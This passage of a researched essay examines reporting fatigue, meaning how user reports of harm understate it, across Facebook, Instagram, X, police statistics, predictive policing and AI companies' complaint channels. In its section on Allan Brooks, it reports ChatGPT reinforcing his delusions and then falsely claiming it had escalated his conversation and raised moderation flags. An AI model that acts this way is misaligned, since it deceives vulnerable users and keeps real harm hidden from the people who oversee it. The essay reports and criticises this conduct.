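The note also proposed "adding friction to the appeals process", but that would have affected people contesting Facebook's decisions, not people filling in the reporting form. The Wall Street Journal's investigation, carried in part by Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, found that in 2019 Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on hate speech complaints and made "other tweaks that reduced the overall number of complaints". The Journal concluded that these changes made Facebook more dependent on AI and inflated the technology's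 apparent success in public statistics. The inflation follows from the formula, in which fewer complaints and fewer successful complaints both raise the proactive rate.

Making a form longer doesn't always reduce complaints. Arturo Béjar led Facebook's work on user protection from 2009 to 2015, when his team built a tool for teenagers who had been bullied or harassed. According to the *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds completed the first version, while 82% completed a later version that had more steps and covered more kinds of problem. Béjar's explanation is that teenagers will take extra steps if the steps help them.

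His team also found that a better form can reduce the number of reports. When the form let teenagers say that somebody was just being annoying, fewer reports needed review, and staff had more time for the serious ones. A fall in reports can therefore mean that users have given up or that they have found more suitable help, and the total looks the same either way.

By 2021, Facebook reported a proactive rate of nearly 98% for hate speech, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech* (2021). In March of that year, a team of Facebook employees estimated that its automated systems were removing posts responsible for only 3% to 5% of views of hate speech. Both figures can be correct because the proactive rate is a share of the hate speech Facebook removed, not of all the hate speech people saw.

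Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said the employees' estimate left out other measures, such as showing suspect posts to fewer people. The company also denied cutting its budget for removing hate speech and said its teams spent more hours on the problem every year. Those hours could have risen even if reviewers spent less time on complaints, since reviewers also check posts the detectors flag.

Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice-president of integrity, agreed in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He preferred to measure prevalence. By that measure, hate speech had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to about 5 in every 10,000 views.

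If that figure is right, hate speech on Facebook was becoming rarer in 2021, so falling complaints weren't hiding a known rise in harm. What happened in 2019 is harder to establish, because prevalence was still a new measure when Fortune (2020) reported a figure of 10 to 11 in every 10,000 views, more than a year after the cost-control note. The Facebook documents better support the narrower claim that a company can improve its published detection figures by receiving and acting on fewer complaints.

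### The Instagram survey

Béjar returned to the company in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team. His daughter had joined Instagram at 14 and started getting sexual requests from strangers. She had tried the reporting tools, and when he asked how often they had helped her, she answered, "Not once". He tells this story in *How To Reduce the Sexual Solicitation of Teens on Instagram*.

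Instagram's researchers used a survey to learn about harm without relying on filed reports. The survey, called the Bad Encounters and Experiences Framework (BEEF), asked hundreds of thousands of users around the world about their experiences in the previous seven days, including bullying, unwelcome nudity and feeling worse after comparing themselves with others. Of those aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances.

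In October 2021 Béjar sent the company's leaders a comparison of survey answers and reports. Each week, 51% of users said they'd had a bad experience on Instagram. Only 1% of those people reported the content, and only 2% of those who reported it got it taken down. Out of 10,000 users, 5,100 had a bad experience, 51 reported it and about one got the content removed.

These proportions cover users in general and many kinds of bad experience, so they don't show how many teenagers reported sexual advances. One successful removal in 5,100 also doesn't mean that Instagram failed the other 5,099. During Béjar's earlier years at Facebook, well over 90% of the problems people reported broke no rule. In half of the cases teenagers described as most intense, the content looked harmless to outsiders. For example, a sarcastic comment from a former friend can hurt badly without giving a moderator a reason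 to remove it.

The survey shows how little of the harm users reported to the company, but not why. Fatigue is one possible reason. Another is that the form had no suitable option. In September 2023, Béjar and the teenagers he knew could find no way for a minor to report unwanted sexual advances in a conversation. Tech Oversight (2025), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, summarises similar testimony from another former employee, Jayakumar. She said that Instagram had no simple way to report child sexual abuse material, and that she had raised this several times after joining in 2020. Someone who can't find the right option may not report harm even the first time, before any earlier report has disappointed them.

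Béjar's figures also do not show the reporting rate falling, because they describe a single period. The Record calls BEEF a recurring survey, so Meta could have compared the survey's results with the number of reports over time.

### Why the survey and the published figures differ

In 2021 Meta estimated that bullying and harassment accounted for 0.08% of views on Instagram. Over the same period, 28% of users said they had witnessed it in the previous week. Béjar argues that Meta's published figure misrepresented how many people encountered the problem.

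The two numbers have different denominators, though, and both could be correct. Suppose that bullying is spread evenly, so that each view has a 0.08% chance of containing it. The chance that somebody sees at least one example in n views is:

1 − (1 − 0.0008)ⁿ

At 410 views a week, or about 59 a day, that chance is 28%, and at 1,000 views a week it is 55%. A tiny share of views can therefore affect a large share of people. Real bullying isn't spread evenly, so the calculation shows only that the figures could both be true.

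The definitions also differ, because the company decides whether content breaks its rules when it measures prevalence, while in the survey users decide whether something was bullying. A measure based mainly on posts in public feeds would also capture little of the harm in private messages. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in a 2025 deposition that most sexually explicit images travelled through private messages, and that Meta had to respect users' privacy when reviewing those.

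In 2020 the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, used Facebook's prevalence figure to estimate that people might see hate speech there as many as 10 billion times a week. Facebook gave a similar warning about this figure, telling Fortune that it gave a broad view of hate speech on the platform and shouldn't be used to infer what an average user experiences. But that limitation is a reason to publish something about users' experience as well.

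Meta has been sceptical of the survey. Mosseri called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in his deposition, and Stone stressed that this one asked about users' experiences and did not review posts, according to Rozen (2026), in *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude*. The objection has some force, because Instagram's researchers first estimated that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted advances in a week, then revised this to 13%. Such estimates need careful checking. But even allowing for a large error, the survey would still show far more harm than reports alone would suggest, and asking users is one of the few ways to learn about unwanted messages they deleted without reporting.

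Béjar repeated his criticisms in August 2026 at a federal trial in California, where several states accused Meta of harming young users. Mekelburg and Poritz (2026) reported in *Ex-Meta Staffer Testifies Daughter, 14, Was Prey on Instagram* that Meta denied wrongdoing and said it had continuously improved its protections.

Meta soon settled without admitting fault, and the terms could provide a useful test. The company must respond within six hours to at least 90% of teenagers' reports of illegal or offensive content in English or Spanish, according to The Korea Times' *What could change for US teens on Instagram and Facebook* (2026). If faster responses encourage reporting, teenagers may send more reports even as they experience less harm. An outsider who saw only the total might think the settlement had failed.

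The California Attorney General says that Meta must also give teenagers a better way to report, so a rise in reports during this test could come from the new tool, the quicker responses or both. Overwatch presented the same difficulty. Meta could also respond to a report without acting on it. Outsiders may not see the results. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit organisation, who expects that the states will have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. Béjar wants someone independent of Meta to measure the harm, which would make it possible to tell a rise in reporting from a rise in abuse.

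### When more recorded crime is good news

Police statistics have the same weakness, since most crimes enter them only when somebody complains and an officer records the complaint. In *The Power of Political Voice* (2012), Lakshmi Iyer, Anandi Mani and colleagues studied what happens when authorities become more responsive. In 1993 India amended its constitution to reserve a third of local council seats for women. States held the required elections at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in recorded crime between states that had already held them and states that hadn't.

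Recorded crimes against women rose by 46% after the reform. Iyer and colleagues concluded that most of the increase came from better reporting, though the figure alone would suggest that electing women had put other women in danger. They found no similar rise in crimes against men or in crimes that don't target one sex, so a general crime wave is an unlikely explanation. Police also made more arrests for crimes against women, which suggests they were taking these cases more seriously.

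A violent backlash against women in public life could also have raised crimes against women without raising other crimes, and arrests would have increased in that case too. The study therefore supports the reporting explanation but doesn't prove that actual violence stayed level. If reporting did improve, more women may have gone to the police, which would raise the reporting rate, or officers may have registered complaints they would once have turned away, which would raise the share of complaints recorded. Only the first change is the opposite of reporting fatigue.

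### A contrary case at X

The rise in user reports at X, formerly Twitter, is evidence that fatigue does not usually outweigh rising harm. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, dismissed much of its staff, including many who worked on moderation, and restored many banned accounts. Twitter's transparency report for the second half of 2021 listed about 11.6 million accounts reported by users. X's report for the first half of 2024 listed about 224 million user reports, roughly 19 times the earlier figure.

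Most or all of that increase could come from a change in what the company counted. The older figure is the number of distinct accounts reported, so an account that a thousand people reported counted once. The newer figure is the number of individual reports. If each reported account drew 19 reports on average, the two totals would reflect the same amount of reporting.

Account suspensions rose from about 1.3 million at Twitter in the second half of 2021 to about 5.3 million at X in the first half of 2024. But reports of hateful conduct rarely led to a suspension. X received nearly 67 million such reports in the first half of 2024 and suspended 2,361 accounts for hateful conduct, or about one for every 28,000 reports, although it also removed or labelled about 5 million posts.

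Even with so few bans, people were still sending X more than 11 million reports of hateful conduct a month. This is evidence against a strong version of the theory, in which weak enforcement reliably stops users from reporting. It doesn't rule out fatigue, because people might have sent many more reports if they had expected a better response. Harm may also have grown faster than the reporting rate fell, and organised false reporting could have inflated the total. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher would need a count of individual reports from before the sale and an estimate of how much abuse users saw in each period.

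## When enforcement is set by the number of reports

A company that misreads one year's reports can make the next year's even more misleading. Suppose its managers base the number of reviewers on the number of reports. When reports fall, they keep fewer reviewers. If those reviewers answer a smaller share of reports, users learn to expect fewer responses and fewer of them report next time, which leads the managers to cut reviewers again.

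This could go on for years without any change in the amount of harm, but it doesn't have to start. Whether it does depends largely on how sharply the managers react.

### A worked illustration

The numbers in this model are invented. Users notice 10,000 harms in every period. Some people report whatever they expect to happen, and they account for 2% of harms. The rest of the reporting rate depends on the answered share, *a*:

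reporting rate = 2% + 10% × a

The company starts with 1,000 reports and answers 80% of them. That gives a reporting rate of 10%, which produces another 1,000 reports, so nothing changes until something disturbs it. After that, the answered share follows the previous period's reports, R:

a = 0.8 × (R ÷ 1,000)^(g − 1), up to a maximum of 1

The exponent g describes how strongly the company's capacity follows the number of reports, R. The company can answer a × R = 800 × (R ÷ 1,000)^g reports. When g is 0, it can always answer 800. When g is 1, capacity rises and falls in proportion to reports. When g is 3, a 40% fall in reports leads managers to cut capacity by 78%, from 800 to 173.

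Now suppose a redesign hides the report button for one period, and reports drop to 600 before the company restores it.

| Period | Fixed capacity (g = 0) | Proportional capacity (g = 1) | Over-reaction (g = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 488 |
| 2 | 867 | 1,000 | 391 |
| 3 | 1,123 | 1,000 | 322 |
| Eventually | 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 |

With fixed capacity, reviewers have time to answer everyone during the lull, which encourages more people to report, and the total swings above and below 1,000 before settling there. With proportional capacity, the share of reports answered stays the same, so reports recover at once. Reports fail to recover only at the company that over-reacts, which ends up answering 5% of 250 reports even though the amount of harm never changed.

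In this model, the spiral occurs only if g is above 2.25, which means the company cuts capacity by more than about 2.25% for each 1% fall in reports. A company that cuts staff in line with their workload stays well below that threshold. It could exceed the threshold by closing a whole queue, since dismissing the only two reviewers who read a language reduces capacity in that language to zero. The company can also over-react when reports rise. If they rise to 1,050, it hires too many people, and the total climbs to 1,200.

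### How well the links hold

There is little direct evidence that the number of reports affects staffing. In the 2019 Facebook cost note that Thalen described, the employee wrote that reductions were "coming no matter what we do" and expected the hate speech team to bear many of them, because much of its enforcement relied on overflow capacity. The reductions were planned for budget reasons, not because complaints had fallen, and Facebook denied making such cuts. A budget cut can reduce the share of reports that get answered, which can lead users to report less. This becomes a loop only if managers then treat the drop in reports as a reason for the next cut.

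Research on crime victims provides better evidence that the response to one report affects whether people report again. *Prior Police Contact and Subsequent Victim Reporting* (Xie, Pogarsky and colleagues, 2006) used an American survey that interviewed people in about 50,000 homes up to seven times, at six-month intervals. Whether victims reported a crime depended partly on how much effort the police had put into investigating their previous one. It made no difference whether the police had made an arrest, or how they had treated somebody else in the household, even after a similar crime.

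If users of online services behave like this, each person becomes discouraged only after the company ignores their own reports. Discouragement would then spread more slowly than in the model, where everyone reacts at once to the overall share of reports the company answers. The first to become discouraged would also be the people who have already made the effort to report.

Powell's *When Victims Don't Call* followed the same national survey from 1992 to 2023. From the mid-2000s, people became twice as likely to name the police as their most important reason for not reporting a crime. Yet the share of crimes that victims reported stayed flat for three decades, so other reasons for silence must have become less common. Low expectations on that scale did not set off a spiral of falling reporting. Perhaps police forces don't shrink when calls do, which would make them more like the company with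 fixed capacity, but we can't tell from Powell's figures.

### What police discover and what people report

Researchers have studied a closely related loop in predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Those records include both crimes that residents report and crimes that officers discover on patrol. Officers can discover crimes only where they patrol, so their discoveries depend on where the software sent them.

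Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this with an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball represents a recorded crime in neighbourhood A, and each black ball one in neighbourhood B. Every day, an officer draws a ball to decide which neighbourhood to visit, then puts it back. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour.

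If she finds a crime on 10% of her visits to A and 11% of her visits to B, she should spend about 52% of her days in B. But Ensign and colleagues proved that she will eventually go there almost every day. B gains balls slightly faster, so she returns there more often and adds still more balls for B, while she misses the crimes in A. If the crime rates are identical, the long-run split of her visits depends on luck and on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start.

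They also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with estimated drug-use incidents of 3.69 and 2.82 a day. The busier area should have received 56.7% of the police, but it ended up with all the police when the records contained only crimes that officers discovered. Giving residents' reports equal weight greatly reduced the error. By the researchers' formula, the busier area's share then settles at about 60%.

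That improvement assumes that residents report crimes at the true rate regardless of where the police go. Ensign and colleagues suspected that this assumption made their results look better. Reporting fatigue would undermine it, because people in a neighbourhood that officers rarely visit might stop calling. The drop in reports would then strengthen the loop that resident reports were supposed to correct.

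The researchers' remedy is to discard discovered crimes in proportion to how often police patrol an area. If officers go to A on 90% of days, the software ignores 90% of the crimes they discover there. In simulations, this restored roughly the right split. But it takes residents' reports at face value, so it can't correct for people who have stopped reporting.

Loops of this kind don't always harm the same people. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) ran 300-day simulations using Baltimore crime records to compare PredPol, a commercial prediction method, with the older practice of sending officers to recent hot spots. Both methods became more biased over time. PredPol was usually fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster. In some settings the extra police went to White neighbourhoods,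 whereas an earlier study of Oakland had found that they went to minority ones. Semsar and colleagues gave every crime the same 40% chance of being reported, so their simulations give little evidence about what happens when some neighbourhoods report less than others.

AI companies discover incidents too, when their classifiers and investigators find accounts breaking the rules. If a company assigns its investigators to the kinds of misuse they found last year, they will probably find more of the same and could miss something new, even if users are as willing to report as before. This claim about AI companies is an inference from the policing models.

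### When some groups report less than others

Fatigue can also misdirect help while the total number of reports stays level. Suppose two language communities each notice 5,000 harms and report 10% of them. The company receives 500 reports from each community and answers 80%. The next year, one community reports 14% and the other 6%, so the total is still 1,000. At the same answer rate, the company would answer 560 reports from the first community and 240 from the second.

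If the company keeps answering 80% of reports in both languages, it now answers 560 of 700 reports from the first community but only 240 of 300 from the second, which suffered just as much. This looks like equal treatment because the response rates match. A manager might reasonably move reviewers from the quiet queue to the busy one, which could widen the gap.

The first people to stop reporting are likely to be bystanders with little to gain and people who find reporting hard. Language can add to the difficulty. In *Update on Myanmar*, Facebook's account of its work there after ethnic violence, Su (2018) acknowledged that people reported little of the bad content in Burmese. Many people didn't know Facebook's rules, and more than 90% of phones in the country used Zawgyi, a font system that couldn't properly display Facebook instructions written in Unicode, the global standard.

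In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) measured how far unequal reporting could distort decisions. Developers of policing software had argued that their products avoided runaway feedback loops by relying on victims' reports instead of arrests. To test this, the researchers simulated six years of crime in Bogotá, using a survey of about 10,000 residents in its 19 districts. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of people had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014, and 13% to 33% of victims had reported it.

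The researchers divided the city into one-kilometre squares and had the software pick the 50 with the highest predicted crime each day as hot spots. The software gave each district about the right number of hot spots when it had data on every crime, but shifted them towards districts where people reported more when it had data only on reported crimes.

Usaquén had the highest share of victims, 18%, and the lowest reporting rate, 13%. The software predicted only 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had there. In Kennedy, where 13% were victims and 28% of them reported the crime, it predicted 126.1% of the correct number. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with little reporting, needed on average 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the software selected it. A much simpler prediction method made similar mistakes. The simulation didn't model police movements, so these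 errors came from unequal reporting alone, with no feedback loop to enlarge them.

Akpinar and colleagues tried correcting the predictions by dividing each district's predicted crime by its reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots in each district closer to the true number, but it often picked the wrong squares, because knowing that a district reports 13% of its crimes isn't enough to work out which streets the other 87% happened on. An AI company that knew how often Portuguese speakers reported harm would have the same difficulty working out which harms they hadn't reported.

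People in richer and better-educated areas report problems to some city services more often. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied complaints to New York's parks department about problems such as fallen trees. They estimated how quickly people report by counting repeat complaints about problems the city already knew about. Even for similar problems, the reporting rate was about three times as high in downtown Manhattan as in parts of Queens. Rates were higher in areas with higher incomes, more graduates and a larger White population. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) compared New York buildings in similar physical condition and found a similar pattern in complaints about heating and hot water.

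Crime reporting follows this pattern less closely. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which victims reported 44% of assaults by one Black person on another, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings of attacker and victim. So a company can't safely assume that the same groups underreport every kind of harm.

Officials can add to the inequality in who reports by choosing whose complaints to accept. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites a study of Kensington in which police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from White working-class residents. The study also found that people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain. Residents whose complaints the police reject then have a reason not to report again.

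People interviewed for *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), a paper on city-run AI, worried about this kind of inequality. They were wary of letting individual reports change a system directly, and the same concern applies to AI models trained on users' ratings.

### What can break the loop

Journalists can complain on behalf of users who have stopped complaining. In 2018, Reuters collected examples of hate speech in Myanmar and found that the vast majority were still on Facebook in early August. Facebook removed the ones Reuters alerted it to and said they had all broken its rules. A journalist writing an article has a reason to contact the company even without expecting a good response. But journalists can't send in complaints every day, and the posts they choose are not a representative sample.

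A company can also hire reviewers when the number of reports doesn't justify it. Despite the low reporting rate, Facebook had more than 60 Myanmar language experts by June 2018 and promised at least 100 by the end of the year. It also expanded automated detection, and Su wrote that the company "can't rely on reports alone".

Public attention can change how often people report harm. *The Effects of Social Movements* (Levy and Mattsson, 2020) compared police reports of sexual crimes with reports of other crimes before and after the MeToo movement spread in late 2017, across 30 countries where interest in the movement varied. Reports of sexual crimes rose by 10% in the first six months, and the effect lasted at least 15 months. In a later version, Levy and Mattsson (2023) used surveys and other crime data to conclude that victims had become more willing to report and that the crimes themselves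 had not increased.

Gauthier's *Measuring Crime Reporting and Incidence* uses the delay between a crime and its report to separate how often crimes are reported from how often they occur in large American cities. It finds that reporting was already rising before the #MeToo movement, which then raised it further. The movement also seemed to deter sex crimes, so reports could rise while harm fell.

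In the over-reacting version of the model, a lasting change of this kind could raise reports at a company stuck at the low resting point of 250. If the share of harms that people report regardless of the response rose from 2% to just over 3.1%, that resting point would disappear and reports would climb again. A short campaign would work only if it pushed reports above 1,000 before it ended.

Regulators and courts can require a company to answer people who submit reports, no matter how many reports it receives. Meta's settlement with American states does this with a six-hour deadline. However, a deadline can't guarantee that anyone has thought about the response.

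In *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), Human Rights Myanmar tracked 232 hateful posts for a month, during which 132 disappeared. It then reported the other 100 from ordinary accounts. Facebook accepted three of the reports, rejected 89 and never decided eight. Most of the rejections arrived exactly 96 or 120 hours after the report, while the acceptances followed no such pattern.

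The group suspects that Facebook automatically rejected some reports when they reached a deadline, but it can't rule out other causes, such as batch processing. If the suspicion is right, Facebook could say it had processed 92% of the reports, while the answered share, which counts only real decisions, was much lower. People who reported posts would have learned to expect little from reporting, even though Facebook met its deadlines. The 100 posts had already stayed up through a month of Facebook's normal moderation, so they may have been harder cases than most.

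### Coordinated false reports

When enforcement follows the number of reports, anyone who can produce a lot of them can influence it. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) announced that Meta had removed a network in Vietnam for mass reporting, an organised effort to get somebody's posts or account taken down. According to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government*, the network targeted government critics and filed hundreds, sometimes thousands, of complaints against them. Global Voices' *How Vietnam's state trolls are undermining free speech and democracy* (2023) reports that mass reporting had often led to the suspension of a page run by the opposition group Viet Tan.

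In Bolivia, Meta found a government-linked network that used fake accounts and mass reporting to suppress opposition figures, according to JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023). Ordinary users also organise mass reporting. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of the Chinese platform Weibo, where fans openly organised to report posts that criticised their favourite celebrities.

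False reports can also discourage honest ones. If a campaign sends 1,000 false reports every period to the company in the earlier example, which can always answer 800, and reviewers can't tell them from real ones, the answered share drops from 80% to 40%. Honest reports fall from 1,000 to 600, then settle at about 680. The company then receives about 1,680 reports in total, 68% more than before the campaign, but about a third fewer reports of real harm.

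Most reports may still be honest. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) compared the number of abuse reports each person filed on Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer site, with the number the site upheld. The two were closely correlated, although the site didn't penalise people for false reports. This is reassuring about everyday users, but it doesn't rule out a few organised campaigns, and any false report that fooled the site's reviewers would have counted as valid.

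A company could protect itself by ignoring sudden bursts of similar complaints, but honest people also cause them. Qiwei and colleagues interviewed someone whose friends helped report an impersonator, and a filter designed to stop mass reporting might have discarded those reports.

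## Abuse and harm reports sent to AI companies

AI companies offer several ways to report harm, and most work best for a specific item, such as a shared chat or an advertisement. But when an assistant harms its own user, the harm may build up over weeks of private conversation. Someone reporting this may have to explain it to support staff, as Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman, tried to do in 2025.

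### Where a report can go

Anyone who opens a shared ChatGPT conversation can click "Report Content", describe the problem and choose a category such as sexual abuse. According to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, they don't need to be signed in, so someone who has never used ChatGPT can report a chat about themselves. The instructions don't mention a reply, and OpenAI may have no address to send one to.

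To report a customised chatbot, or GPT, a user opens it, taps its name and chooses "Report". OpenAI warns that on Android, a user who has already started chatting must take an extra step to report the GPT itself and not just their own conversation. Users can also report advertisements in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's general web form, *Report Content*, covers anything else that may be illegal or against the company's rules, except copyright and trademark complaints, which require other forms. The form asks for web addresses "where available" and whether the reporter thinks the content is illegal. A private conversation has no address that an outsider could open unless the user creates a shared link.

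Users in Britain and Australia can also complain that OpenAI is breaking their country's online safety law. On the Australian form, OpenAI asks people who think something is illegal to explain why in detail and name the specific law if they can. It warns that it may be unable to act without enough information. Reviewers have good reason to want this detail, but few distressed users could name the section of an Act that a chatbot's answer had broken.

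OpenAI promises to tell people the outcome "as appropriate", which lets the company decide who hears back. Anthropic takes reports by email or thumbs-down. Mistral has a form, and *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* explains that anyone who uses it gives the company the right to access the reported content, including what the user typed. Reviewers can hardly judge a conversation without reading it, but this makes reporting harder for someone whose conversation was humiliating.

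Some people give up looking for a form to report a problem. In *Just trying to help report errors*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a newcomer describes how the safety system refused their request for a picture from an image model. The newcomer was told in the error message to contact the help site if the refusal was a mistake. Hoping to help improve the model, they went there but found no form. Another forum member explained that such reports usually have to go through a chat widget in the corner of the page. This is one anecdote, about a blocked request and not a harmful answer, but the effort of reporting was putting off a willing volunteer before anyone at OpenAI could respond.

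### Allan Brooks's report

*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes a conversation between ChatGPT and Brooks, who had no history of mental illness when it began. Over 300 hours, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. He stopped believing this after about three weeks, with help from Google's chatbot, Gemini.

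Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, partly on safety, later analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) begins with what happened after Brooks realised that ChatGPT had been reinforcing his delusions.

Brooks wrote that somebody needed to report this to OpenAI immediately. ChatGPT replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now" and that OpenAI would take it seriously. When Brooks asked whether that was true, ChatGPT said that it had manually raised a critical moderation flag, in addition to one his distress had triggered automatically. A few hours later he asked about the report's status, and ChatGPT replied that "multiple critical flags" had been submitted and that the conversation was awaiting human review as a high-severity incident.

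ChatGPT had made all of this up. It couldn't send a conversation to a human reviewer, and it couldn't see whether an automatic system had flagged one. Adler found the messages so convincing that he wondered whether OpenAI had added the feature after he left, so he asked the company, which confirmed that ChatGPT could do neither.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team to "formally report a deeply troubling experience". He explained that ChatGPT had encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to warn the National Security Agency about security vulnerabilities. He said the experience had affected him severely, that he feared for other users, and that he could supply the full transcripts.

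After some exchanges with an automated screening system, Brooks received a personal reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it stored about him. He asked whether anyone had read his email, repeated that he was reporting psychological harm, and requested "immediate escalation" to the Trust & Safety or legal team. The second reply said that chatbots sometimes get things wrong and suggested clicking thumbs-down on bad answers. Brooks wrote again and attached files of excerpts, but OpenAI still didn't engage with the details.

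Adler could see only what Brooks received, so somebody at OpenAI may have read the report and passed it on without telling Brooks. But the replies gave Brooks no reason to think so. A company that counted every email with a reply as answered would count all of Brooks's emails as answered, even though nobody had told him of any decision about the harm he reported.

Adler has some sympathy for the company, because its support team receives an enormous number of questions and many of the staff aren't equipped to deal with people in crisis. He recommends staffing the team properly, which would mean spending more on a channel where most messages are probably routine.

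At the time, OpenAI had few other ways of noticing what had happened to Brooks. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and weren't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Executives had received an early sign of the problem in emails from users in March 2025, before Brooks's ordeal in May, but the staff who received his report apparently didn't recognise it.

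OpenAI also had safety tools that might have helped. When Adler tried them on the transcripts, they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. He told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". His test shows that the tools could detect the behaviour, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI was running them on Brooks's conversation at the time.

When Nolan asked about Adler's findings, OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. The company said it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, by directing them to professional help, strengthening safeguards and encouraging breaks in long sessions. It also announced changes to help ChatGPT detect distress. These measures may prevent some cases like Brooks's, but none addresses how support staff handle a report or what ChatGPT says when a user tries to make one.

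Brooks wrote to the company three times and then took his story to the New York Times, so he didn't behave like someone with reporting fatigue. The cost-benefit model would predict his persistence because he had a great deal at stake, but for the same reason he is a poor guide to what most users would do after the first generic reply.

### Reports that never leave the chat

Brooks was suspicious enough to check ChatGPT's claims and then contact a human. A more trusting user would have stopped after the first promise, believing she had reported the harm, and OpenAI would have received no report.

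This isn't reporting fatigue, since she stays silent because she expects a response, but it lowers the reporting rate in the same way.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 users decide to report something. Thirty tell the chatbot first, and 20 of those don't file a report because they believe its promise to pass the complaint on. The company receives 80 reports. If it answers them all, its records will show a 100% response rate, although a fifth of the people who tried to report never get a reply.

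Those 20 people may then become fatigued. As they see it, the company accepted a serious report and ignored it, so they have less reason to report the next problem. The company can't connect their later silence with an unanswered report, because it has no record of one.

Nobody has published an estimate of how often this happens. Adler mentions one other case, in which a distressed man believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives, which it has no way to do. He died in a confrontation with police in April 2025.

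Adler proposes giving the chatbot an up-to-date list of its own features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. A chatbot that can't file a report could then tell the user so and link to the form. The company could also recover some of the missing reports by searching past conversations for false promises of escalation, but users may not want anyone to read their private chats. A receipt with a reference number would also help, but only if users knew that a real report always produces one, since a chatbot can easily invent a number too.

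### The people who read disturbing chats

OpenAI's human reviewers mostly see conversations that automated systems have flagged. *Helping people when they need it most* explains that when OpenAI detects users planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team that can ban accounts. It says that ChatGPT instead directs users who express suicidal intent to professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. A user in Brooks's position, deluded but not planning to hurt anyone, doesn't clearly fit either description.

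OpenAI's review team may already be overloaded. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content. A woman called Sarah, who used to do this work, felt as though she read people's diaries for a living.

If the same reviewers also handle user reports, persuading more people to report would lengthen the backlog. Like the fixed-capacity company in the earlier model, OpenAI would answer a smaller share of reports, which would discourage some of the people who sent them. It could avoid this by assigning separate staff to user reports, or by first reviewing chats that both a user and a classifier have flagged.

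OpenAI has started to publish how many referrals it makes to law enforcement. It made more than 200 between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many referrals began with a report from a worried relative or a stranger, and how many with a classifier. The total also doesn't show how many of the people referred were dangerous.

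In the same announcement, OpenAI said ChatGPT will be more cautious with information someone could misuse if the user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence. The company is also working on automated ways to intervene when someone seems fixated on violence, including ending the chat. These safeguards depend on OpenAI's systems recognising danger, so reporting fatigue shouldn't weaken them. They would do little about harms the systems haven't been designed to recognise, which was the case with delusions in early 2025.

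User reports could become more important if OpenAI carries out its plan to encrypt messages on users' devices so that nobody else, including the company, can read them. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and a "small, highly vetted team" would see only the most serious, such as threats to someone's life. Staff could then learn about unfamiliar or less serious harms mainly from users who chose to report them. The company would also have fewer ways to notice that people had stopped reporting.

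### Complaints that go elsewhere

People who can't get through to a company may complain to a regulator instead. Between January 2023 and August 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, received about 200 complaints that mentioned ChatGPT. WIRED obtained them through a public records request and found that most were about ordinary problems, such as cancelling a subscription. But at least seven people described delusions, paranoia or other severe psychological crises.

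Several complainants said they went to the FTC because they couldn't reach anyone at OpenAI. The company told WIRED that trained support staff assess incoming messages and escalate sensitive ones. Both accounts could be accurate if staff recognise some serious cases and miss others, as they seem to have missed Brooks's.

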